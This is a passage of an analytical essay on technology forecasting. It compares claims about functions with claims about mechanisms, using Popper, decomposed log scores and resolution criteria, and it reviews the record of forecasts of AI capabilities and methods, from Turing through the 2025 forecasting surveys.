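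The economist Bryan Caplan, the most accurate forecaster in Luu's collection, had won all 23 of his bets without relying on technical knowledge. He mostly waited for other people to say something rash and bet against it, but nobody could have used this method to foresee the web. Expertise also barely affected the accuracy of the older predictions that Wise checked.

Forecasters can think hard about mechanisms and still be wrong. The physicist Michio Kaku was unusual among the futurists in expecting chip technology to reach its limits. In his 1997 book *Visions*, he argued that manufacturers would exhaust the potential of ultraviolet light, which they use to print circuits, and would have to switch to X-rays or electron beams. He expected those to reach their limits too, and computers based on light, molecules or DNA to make the microprocessor obsolete by 2020. Luu read about half the book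 and scored its predictions as 3 percent accurate. Kaku was right to look for limits, but he also predicted what would replace each technology, and each of those predictions added more ways to be wrong.

### Using the mechanism without predicting it

Part of this dispute disappears once you separate what a forecaster knows from what the forecaster claims. Suppose two people in 2000 have to say whether ordinary programs will speed up as much in the next ten years as in the last ten. The claim doesn't mention transistors, so it passes the substitution test. Both people think the chance is 80 percent if Dennard scaling continues and 20 percent if it ends, since engineers might find some other way to speed programs up. (These numbers are invented.)

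The first person has seen only the graph, and assumes there is a 90 percent chance that whatever has kept it going will continue. That person's forecast is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The other is a chip engineer who knows about leakage, and gives Dennard scaling only a 10 percent chance:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The engineer used the mechanism as evidence for the claim, but the claim itself didn't specify a mechanism. It would still have come true if somebody had invented a completely different kind of fast processor, and the engineer had allowed for that. Kurzweil's prediction of carbon-nanotube chips would have failed if another kind of chip had been used instead.

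According to Luu, a reasonable forecast in 2000 about the computers of 2022 would have been a distribution, with a lot of weight on much slower progress and some on a portfolio of ideas that might have kept performance improving. Making such a forecast requires a lot of engineering knowledge, but the result is still a forecast of performance. Farmer and Lafond, who forecast from trends, similarly think forecasters should use expert opinion alongside trends, and they expect methods that account for more factors to improve on theirs.

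For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three, which is a reason not to let experts overrule a trend too easily. It seems sensible to start with the trend and its usual forecast errors, and to depart from it only for a reason as specific as current leaking from transistors.

This compromise doesn't help much when there is only one way to achieve the function. The physicist Gerard O'Neill made a good argument that someone could safely have predicted the car before anybody invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would have worked too. But in 1981 he also predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, and rockets are the only way anyone has ever got people into space. He assumed that reusable rockets would soon be able to carry several hundred million people a year. The colonies couldn't happen without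 such rockets, so leaving the rockets out of the forecast wouldn't have made it any safer.

Having many ways to improve a technology also doesn't help if the same physical limit blocks all of them. Koh and Magee found that the efficiency of turning fuel into light had been improving by 3.6 percent a year, and that modern lighting turned about 10 percent of the energy into light. At that rate, efficiency would reach 100 percent in 65 years, and no lamp of any design can exceed that. A limit on one device is much less serious. When the performance of alternating-current transmission lines began to level off, engineers could switch to high-voltage direct current, and the trend continued.

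Magee suggests that technologies that improve by getting smaller are likely to be further from their limits than those that improve by getting bigger, such as wind turbines. This helps explain why chips had so much room to improve, but nobody in 2000 could have used it to predict what would happen when Dennard scaling ended. Engineers knew they were approaching a limit on silicon transistors, but they couldn't be sure whether it would also limit the speed of ordinary programs, as it largely has so far.

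## What does a forecast lose when it leaves the mechanism out?

A forecast of how fast programs will run is safer if it doesn't mention transistors, but it is also less informative. The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, illustrated this exchange with the weather. Call "it will rain on Friday" *a* and "it will be fine on Saturday" *b*. Someone who predicts both tells you more than someone who predicts only one of them, and is less likely to be right. If Ct is the content of a statement and p is its probability, then

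Ct(*a*) ≤ Ct(*ab*) ≥ Ct(*b*)

p(*a*) ≥ p(*ab*) ≤ p(*b*)

"Airliners will land in fog" is like the Friday forecast, and "they will do it by radio" is like the Saturday one.

Popper's preference for daring theories isn't a good argument for bold forecasts about mechanisms. He was choosing theories to test, and he said that a scientist should pick the one most worth criticising, which needn't be the one most worth accepting. An airport manager deciding how to spend money has to act on a forecast before anyone has tested it, and so needs to know how likely it is to be true. But Popper preferred daring theories because he concluded that scientists who want to know more can't also aim for highly probable ones, and that does show that we learn less from a function claim in return for its safety.

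In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) defined the empirical content of a statement as the set of possible observations that would contradict it. The prediction that an airliner will land in fog by 1970 would be contradicted if none had done so by then. If the prediction adds "by radio", it would also be contradicted if airliners had landed in fog only by other methods. Popper assigned zero falsifiability to statements that merely assert that something exists, without saying where or when, so a forecast loses all its content if it drops the date but only some if it drops the mechanism.

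### General or vague?

A general claim is one that many different outcomes would make true. It is easy to mistake for a vague claim, where nobody can say which outcomes would make it true.

Popper compared the statement that all planets move in circles with the statement that they all move in ellipses. A circle is one kind of ellipse, so the statement about ellipses allows more orbits and has less content. It is less precise but not vague, because an astronomer with enough observations can tell whether an orbit fits an ellipse, and could reject the theory if it didn't. It also turned out to be very nearly right, after astronomers had spent many centuries on circles. A statement that planets move in "roundish" paths would be vague, because nobody would know what counted against it.

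A function claim can be like the ellipse, general and still sharp, and a mechanism claim can be vague:

| | A judge could tell whether it came true | A judge could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Any method counts | By 1970 an airliner with paying passengers will land when the pilot can't see the runway | By 1970 aviation will have largely mastered the weather |
| Only one method counts | By 1970 such an airliner will land by following a radio beam | By 1970 radio will be central to mastering the weather |

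A forecaster can also recover some of the lost content without naming a method, by setting a stricter standard for the function. Predicting that a system will work "at every large airport in Europe" rules out more than predicting that it will work "at one airport", and adding "on 99 days in 100" rules out still more.

Vague claims are hard to refute partly because the people who make them can decide later what they meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's complaint that Marxists began with real predictions but added new assumptions when those predictions failed. He wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Forecasters can do this by writing the resolution criteria before the outcome is known.

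A forecasting tournament asked whether the French or Swiss medical teams investigating the death of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, would find evidence of polonium in his remains. The question was precise but left the mechanism open. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls that some people with strong opinions read it as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The best forecasters listed the ways polonium could have got into his body, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of polonium, which, as Tetlock says, doesn't mean that Israel killed him. The people who answered no had in effect added a mechanism to the question, which made their forecasts worse.

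### Scoring the function and the route separately

The forecaster in the earlier example thought that a function had a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2035: 35 percent by route A, 20 by B and 15 by C. Suppose it arrives by route A. The log score for the function is

ln 0.70 = −0.357

and the score for naming the route that occurred is

ln 0.35 = −1.050

Closer to zero is better, so it looks as if the forecaster has paid a penalty for mentioning the route. But the forecaster also thought that, if the function arrived at all, the chance that it would be by route A was 0.35/0.70, or one half. The logarithm of one half is −0.693, and

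−0.357 + (−0.693) = −1.050

The worse score is therefore the function score plus a score for a further question: if the function arrives, how? Here are the two parts for each outcome:

| Outcome | Function | Route, given the function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by A | −0.36 | −0.69 | −1.05 |
| Arrives by B | −0.36 | −1.25 | −1.61 |
| Arrives by C | −0.36 | −1.54 | −1.90 |
| Doesn't arrive by 2035 | −1.20 | not scored | −1.20 |

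The scores −0.357 and −1.050 are for different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that people who predict functions are better forecasters. A forecaster who states the function and the route separately keeps the robust claim, which scores the same whichever route succeeds, and adds a testable one. If a forecaster publishes only "35 percent for route A", readers can't work out how likely the function is.

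The route part can also distinguish between forecasters who tie on the function part. If a rival also gives the function 70 percent, the two will tie on that part whatever happens. But suppose the rival thinks the three routes are equally likely. Then our forecaster beats the rival by 0.405 if A succeeds, but loses by 0.154 if B does and by 0.442 if C does.

However, this is a slow way to find out who knows more. Even if our forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the average lead is only about 0.045 per forecast, and luck could easily hide it until the two had made well over a hundred similar forecasts. The lead would show up sooner if they disagreed more.

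A good record on functions alone can also be uninformative. Suppose 70 percent of the functions forecast in a field arrive on time, and a forecaster gives every one of them a 70 percent chance. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, but doesn't help anyone decide which functions to prepare for. Tetlock makes the same complaint about forecasters who only say 60 or 40 percent.

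Splitting the forecast also helps when an unexpected route succeeds. So far, the forecaster has given unnamed routes no probability. If one succeeds, the route part of the score is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. (Tetlock calls this sort of scoring "capital punishment" for people who claim certainty and are wrong.) If the forecaster sets aside 5 percent for unnamed routes, the function's probability becomes 75 percent. If an unnamed route then succeeds, the function part is −0.288 and the route part is −2.708. The separate scores show more clearly than their total that the forecaster was right to expect the function but badly surprised by the route.

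### Forecasts that are hard to mark

These calculations assume that a judge can tell whether the function arrived. Mullins collected some evidence on how often this is difficult. For each of the 435 long-range forecasts in the 2018 study, the analysts rated how much interpretation they had needed to check it:

- None: 22 percent.
- A little: 37 percent.
- A moderate amount: 37 percent.
- A lot: 4 percent.
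- All interpretation: 0 percent.

Having to convert units counted as a small problem. Having to guess the definition of an important word counted as a bigger one, as when a forecast about the energy used by "automobiles" didn't say whether it included buses and trucks. Some forecasts gave a city's population without saying whether they included the suburbs, and others were about a "lower middle class" without specifying an income.

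Other forecasts were clear at first but became unclear later. At least 17 used gross national product, a term that Mullins says became obsolete in the 1990s, and at least eight were about places that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. The forecasters could hardly have foreseen this, but a forecaster today can specify how to judge a forecast if a statistic or country it mentions disappears. None of these problems came from leaving out a mechanism.

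It is unclear whether forecasts that need a lot of interpretation succeed more often, as they might if judges interpret them generously. Mullins compared interpretation with success only document by document, and didn't test the relationship statistically. Across the 12 documents with ten or more checked forecasts, those with a larger share needing at least moderate interpretation had higher success rates, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the correlation is close to zero without NASA's *Outlook for Space*, where 79 percent of the forecasts needed moderate interpretation and 68 percent succeeded. Twelve documents that used different methods on different subjects are too little evidence to establish a relationship either way, and the interpretation rating also depends on how well a forecast matched the available data, which has little to do with vagueness.

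The ratings also leave out the worst cases, since the analysts could only rate forecasts they had managed to check. Luu graded well-known futurists but gave no accuracy figure for John Naisbitt, who predicted trends by analysing newspapers, or for Alvin Toffler, because their predictions were mostly too vague. Luu still thought Naisbitt had probably been better on the big picture than almost any other futurist on the list. This could be because Naisbitt was good at predicting the big picture, or because vague predictions are easy to agree with afterwards.

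### Measuring a function

Forecasters usually fix vagueness with a proxy measure, a number that stands in for the function, but that number usually depends on a particular way of achieving the function. In 1970, a forecaster could sensibly have measured whether people could see each other while they talked by counting the video calls that telephone companies billed for. Today that count would miss nearly all video calls, because people make them through apps that don't bill by the call. The forecast's resolution criteria would therefore fail the substitution test, even though the claim itself would pass.

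So it makes sense to apply the substitution test both to the claim and to the rule for judging it. A forecaster can fix the billing problem by counting calls however people make them, but a rule can also become too loose. Parallel Forecast lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about. The forecast "Two people in different cities will be able to see each other while they talk" was true by 1936, when the German post office opened public video booths in Berlin and Leipzig. To exclude those booths without excluding smartphones, the forecast has to mention price or availability, which are still about what the user gets.

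Another approach is to leave the function loosely defined and ask people to judge it. Tetlock describes how Drazen Prelec of MIT suggested handling the question of whether Russia is becoming more aggressive. Forecasters would predict whether a panel of Russia experts will say that it is at the end of the following year. Nobody has to define aggression, but a forecaster who is right about Russia could still mispredict the panel's judgment.

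Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking teams of very accurate forecasters to predict the median answer of another such team. This method gives a score within days, even for questions that will take decades to resolve. They acknowledge that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared misconception. The method therefore seems best as a supplement to questions about the world, which is mostly how they want to use it.

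### Precise questions and important ones

A precise question with a good measure may still not be worth answering. Tetlock says forecasting tournaments face a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Governments want to know whether the euro is stable or what China intends, but nobody can settle such questions cleanly on a given date. Organisers can settle a question about Spanish bond yields, but Tetlock concedes that they would learn little from the answer about whether the euro will survive.

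Function claims and mechanism claims both involve a trade-off between importance and ease of judging. "Flying will no longer depend on the weather" is an important claim, but it is hard to judge. Passengers would have little interest in "this airline will fit radio altimeters next year", although it is easy to judge. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, experts rated possible research questions about AI forecasting, and the question of which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions ranked third.

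Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of small questions about each big one. For China, these might cover clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. People on each side of the debate would say in advance how likely each event is if their own view is correct. Suppose the pessimists put the probability of a clash at 60 percent and the optimists put it at 20 percent. If a clash happens, an onlooker should triple the odds that the pessimists are right.

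Margaret Levi, who attended Tetlock's class, objected that each event might be a response to some particular circumstance, and that together they might not amount to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would tip the debate one way or the other. A forecaster might also count the same evidence several times, so Karger and colleagues want indicators that correlate strongly with the big outcome but weakly with each other.

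They also propose a way to tell a useful small question from a useless one. Suppose that *X* is the outcome people care about and *A* is an event that will be settled sooner. Several forecasters give the probability of *X* if *A* happens and if it doesn't. Then

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(*X* given *A*) − mean p(*X* given not *A*)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

The numerator is how much *A* would change the average forecast. The denominator is how much the forecasters disagree once they know about *A*, plus ε, a small number that avoids division by zero. In one of their examples, *A* is AI scoring above 70 percent on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, and *X* is world economic growth above 15 percent a year by 2045. The probability of *X* is 45 percent if *A* happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. If the forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of 10 points in each case,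 the ratio would be about 3.5. If *A* is instead the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the probability of *X* is 15 percent either way and the ratio is zero.

The ratio measures what forecasters believe is informative, and they could all be wrong. The example's diagram also labels a high score on APPS "strong at software engineering", but the score is an imperfect proxy for that. APPS consists of self-contained problems with automatic tests, while much of a software engineer's work is finding out what a customer wants and changing a large program without breaking it.

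### What the mechanism is good for

Mechanism claims can make good early questions, because a component usually has to work before anyone can build the system that needs it. In the three-route example, suppose the forecaster gives route A an even chance of producing a working prototype by 2029. The forecaster puts the chance of the function arriving by 2035 at 85 percent with the prototype and 55 percent without it, which averages to the original 70 percent. In 2029, six years before the deadline, a planner will learn which estimate applies and can begin to judge the forecaster.

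Engineers already grade this sort of progress with NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from a demonstration in the laboratory to use on a mission. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described them at Tetlock's class, and Peter Lee said that DARPA, the American military research agency, had used them to guide its spending. The scale grades a particular technology, so you can't apply it to "landing in fog" until somebody proposes a way to do it. But early questions don't have to be about mechanisms. A score on APPS, for example, measures capability.

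A forecast that includes the mechanism also helps show whether the forecaster was right for the right reason. John Elfreth Watkins was right about fast Atlantic crossings but wrong about ships, and someone who knew only that he was right about the crossings might have trusted his advice about shipyards. We can't learn from the large studies how often forecasters are right for the wrong reason. Mullins's rules excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that nobody could verify them.

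Karger and colleagues suggest testing explanations by whether they help other people to forecast. If a reader's probability was *p* before seeing an explanation and changes by *Δ*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the explanation earns

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *Δ* − *y*)²

averaged over all its readers. Suppose an account of how radio beams work persuades someone to raise the chance of landing in fog from 50 to 70 percent. If airliners do land in fog, the explanation earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If they don't, it loses 0.24. This tests the explanation without anyone having to predict that radio will be the method. It doesn't prove that the explanation is true, since a bad theory can also push people in the right direction, but a bad theory is less likely to keep doing so on question after question.

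Mechanism claims are most clearly useful in practice when someone wants to prevent a function. Suppose the function is forging banknotes that shops will accept. Route A is better printing, route B is stealing genuine paper, and route C is tricking the machines that check the notes. A central bank can introduce a new ink to block route A or post guards at the paper mill to block route B. If forgers who are stopped on one route never succeed by another, the ink cuts the chance of successful forgery from 70 to 35 percent, and the guards cut it from 70 to 50 percent.

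Karger and colleagues would rank such measures by how much each reduces the probability per dollar. If the ink costs ten times as much as the guards, the guards are the better buy, because they reduce the probability by more than half as much for a tenth of the money. But if forgers who can't print good notes start stealing paper instead, the ink may barely reduce the probability at all. The bank can't work out any of this from a forecast of 70 percent alone.

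## Have forecasts of AI capabilities done better than forecasts of AI methods?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing forecast both a function and a component of future computers. He wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. In the game, the interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which.

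Turing was counting in binary digits, and 10⁹ of them come to about 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a good home computer in 2000. So he was right about the component, but no program of 2000 came close to the function. That arrived about 25 years late. In five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. (The model had instructions to play a particular character, and needed vastly more storage than Turing allowed.)

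Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made one of the field's worst forecasts without specifying a mechanism. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The forecast passes the substitution test, since any kind of machine could have made it true. But it was false in 1985 and is still false at the end of 2026, when nobody has a robot that can rewire an old house.

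Turing and Simon both expected too much too soon. Forecasters in the 2020s have more often made the opposite mistake.

### Experts who answered both questions

Researchers rarely ask the same people both what AI will be able to do and how it will do it. Müller and Bostrom asked both in a survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The invitees included attendees of two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

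The function was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most lines of work. Before giving any dates, respondents ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to it. They could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and the average respondent ticked nearly five. Some of the results were:

- Cognitive science: 47.9 percent.
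- Artificial neural networks: 39.6 percent.
- Faster computing hardware: 37.3 percent.
- Large-scale datasets: 35.5 percent.
- A method that nobody knew yet: 32.5 percent.
- Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer: 29 percent.
- Logic-based systems: 21.3 percent.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers train on enormous datasets using very fast hardware. Those three options came fourth to sixth in the experts' ranking. That isn't a bad result, but a funder who followed the ranking would have started with cognitive science, then "integrated cognitive architectures" and algorithms from neuroscience. The experts also disagreed about emulation. It was chosen by 46 percent of those who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the most cited authors.

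The respondents' median forecast gave the function a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. It's too early to score this forecast, but nothing since has made it seem unreasonable. Müller and Bostrom checked whether people who favoured a particular approach expected later dates, and found no relevant correlation. So the respondents' dates apparently didn't depend much on their views about mechanisms, and someone could have given a sensible date while expecting the wrong method.

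This is the closest thing to a direct comparison in AI, but it's a loose one. Ticking "neural networks" isn't a prediction that they will succeed first, and you can't give it a log score. Cognitive science is also such a broad label that its supporters could claim some of the credit for neural networks.

### Which way the errors ran

Nearly all the forecasts that have been properly scored are about capabilities. The 169 participants in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

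Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about scores on benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that AI achieved, and the superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. The average across these three questions and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad was 24.6 percent for the experts and 9.7 percent for the superforecasters.

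Improvements to the same few models raised all the scores together, so these aren't four independent mistakes. But they fit with the results of an earlier forecasting contest, which the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), results on benchmarks such as MATH fell far out in the optimistic tail of the forecasts. A group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and did so again the following year, when machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated. Metaculus and Steinhardt did best.

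People don't always underestimate functions. In the 2022 tournament, the same participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

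By the end of 2024 people who followed AI closely had adjusted. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcomes:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
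|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

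The first five rows are capability claims, and the median forecast was nearly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. The last two rows are impact claims, and the forecasts for both were badly wrong, in opposite directions. Wise found the same pattern in predictions from before 1940. The evidence here is weaker because the forecasters had some help with the benchmarks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

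The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The questions didn't specify a method, but answering them depended on OpenAI keeping its rating system.

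Other forecasters have also had to shorten their timelines. In 2022 two researchers bet that certain AI milestones would take longer than their opponents thought, and *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes one bettor's later explanation that "my AI timelines were simply too long". But AI Futures Project found that parts of its own scenario for 2025 had predicted faster progress than occurred.

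### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the survey for 2025. According to the blog, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she tried a different kind of forecast, describing two tasks in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one.

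Planned Obsolescence (2026) went through all ten in August. AI had clearly managed two of them, playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a passable text-and-pictures game from a one-paragraph prompt. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party or write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI had found proofs good enough for such a paper, but people doubted that it could explain them well enough. It hadn't yet managed the other five, and was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

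Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she expected. She bases this more on how early some of them arrived, especially in mathematics, than on how many there were. Her probabilities imply that AI should manage five of the ten tasks by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if successes came at a steady rate. AI had managed between two and five by then, depending on how you treat the doubtful cases, so the count alone doesn't show that progress was faster than she expected.

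Cotra also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. This bias probably affects every scored capability forecast, because developers can train models using any automatic check that a judge can use to score the forecast. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated progress on tests like MATH without underestimating progress on tasks that are harder to specify and check, such as planning a wedding.

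Several of the ten predictions also combine claims about function with conditions on method. The AI playing Pokémon had to manage without special training and with only generic supporting software. The harder games task was to match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2, and one attempt relied on software optimised for the game. It played far too badly to qualify, but if it had played well, Cotra would have had to decide whether the software disqualified it.

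### Sorting 69 forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record that includes forecasts of methods. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial successes. According to the report, the misses are more often wrong about timing than direction.

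State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) prints every forecast with its verdict, so it's possible to sort them as in the two lists of older predictions. Most are about deals, laws, sales, or which company or country would have a breakthrough of some unspecified kind. Only 14 are mainly about what AI would be able to do or how people would build it. (The involvement of AI doesn't count as a mechanism here, since otherwise every one of the forecasts would specify one.)

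| Kind of claim | Hit | Partial | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Method | 6 | 1 | 3 |

With half credit for partial successes, the capability claims score 63 percent and the method claims 65 percent. The correct capability claims were that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and that a machine-learning conference or workshop would accept an AI-generated paper. The incorrect one was that a drug discovered with machine learning would succeed in trials by 2019. The correct method claims include a forecast that attention-based networks, the kind behind modern language models, would come to dominate computer vision. The incorrect ones include a forecast of a DeepMind model with 10 billion parameters that would learn from rewards and handle several kinds of data.

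The writers graded their own forecasts, and were generous with some of those about methods. In 2021 they predicted that a small hybrid network would match the best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They marked this as a hit, citing a network that scored 89.53 percent against 90.88, with about a fifth of the parameters. They also predicted that agents using transformers would surpass human performance in rich game worlds, and counted this as a hit because two projects had made "progress in this direction". By their own definition, both should be partial successes, which would cut the score for claims about methods to 55 percent.

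The list has only four capability claims, so none of these differences is meaningful. But it does show that people can predict methods reasonably well one year ahead, when the method often already exists in a lab. For example, the paper that made attention-based networks famous in computer vision appeared in October 2020, the same month as the forecast about them. The experts whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed had a much harder task because they were predicting further ahead.

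### Emulations, symbols and scale

The best-known forecasts about AI methods look further ahead. In an extract from his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that the first robots smart enough to replace human workers wholesale would be brain emulations, or "ems". Making one would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, working out how each kind of cell processes signals, and running the resulting model on a computer. Hanson expected the technology to be ready within a hundred years, and possibly within a few decades.

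Hanson made the bold claim that there could be a whole era of ems, or emulated human brains, before ordinary AI caught up. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, answers people who think ems would build AI by the usual methods almost as soon as ems existed. They imagine a million brilliant em researchers, each running at a million times human speed, getting through three centuries of research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replies that an em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford this.

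Ordinary AI has instead advanced much faster than brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes the state of emulation in 2026, relying mainly on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a tiny worm, whose wiring diagram scientists have had for nearly forty years. The simulated worm can move but can't learn. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a mouse brain, and scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, human emulation is probably a few decades away.

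Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, on whether ems or AI that can replace workers wholesale will come first. Barnett posted the question on Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in autumn 2024 forecasters there gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. The bet is still open because nobody has built either one. Without the ems, Hanson's forecast is that machines able to do almost any job could arrive within a century and perhaps within a few decades. Many people would have found that rash in 2016, but it now looks like the best part of his forecast.

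At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the current paradigm of language models a shelf life of three to five years. Within five years, he said, "nobody in their right mind would be using them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system. This is a clear forecast about a mechanism, with a deadline of January 2030. Nearly two years later, language models are still at the centre of all the leading general-purpose systems and have become much more capable. The evidence so far is against the forecast, but its deadline hasn't passed.

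An earlier forecast of LeCun's has failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that the things on a table move when you push the table, and that a model trained on text would never learn this, not even "GPT-5000". By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 was answering such questions correctly. LeCun knew far more about how neural networks learn than most of the people who disagreed with him. Like the chip engineer who knew about leaking transistors, he used his knowledge of a mechanism to forecast a function, but he was too sure that the limit was real.

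The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he called for a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach", and in 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that capabilities had reached a limit, progress over the next four years proved him wrong. But many language models now write and run programs to help answer questions, and programs are symbolic. In July 2025 Marcus argued that this had vindicated him. His critics can reply that the network decides what to program and does most of the task itself. The dispute is hard to settle because Marcus never specified how much of a system has to be symbolic for it to count as a hybrid.

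Marcus made a clearer forecast when he turned to functions. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a bet on whether AI could do at least three of five things by the end of 2029. These included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The result of the bet would not show whether Marcus was right about hybrids.

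On the other side, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that once we have a suitable architecture, we can "simply train ever larger [neural networks] and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". This was a much better guide to the following years than Marcus's prediction of a wall. Whether size was sufficient is harder to say. Since 2024, a lot of the improvement has come from rewarding models for correct answers and letting them reason for longer, which could be considered either another kind of scaling or a separate ingredient. Gwern also gave no date or threshold, so the claim can't be shown to be false by any particular date. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder claim in 2024, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". His forecast has a date, but it predicts a capability and uses scale as the evidence.

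Comparing these claims with the tournament results doesn't show that capabilities are easier to predict. The tournament participants gave probabilities for particular scores a few years ahead. Hanson, LeCun, Marcus and Gwern made broad claims in books, interviews and essays, usually without probabilities, and those claims are famous partly because so many people disagreed with them. Very few forecasts of AI methods have been properly scored. A fairer comparison needs a single event for which people had expectations about both what AI would do and which method would achieve it.

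### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students. They get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Roughly the top twelfth win gold medals.

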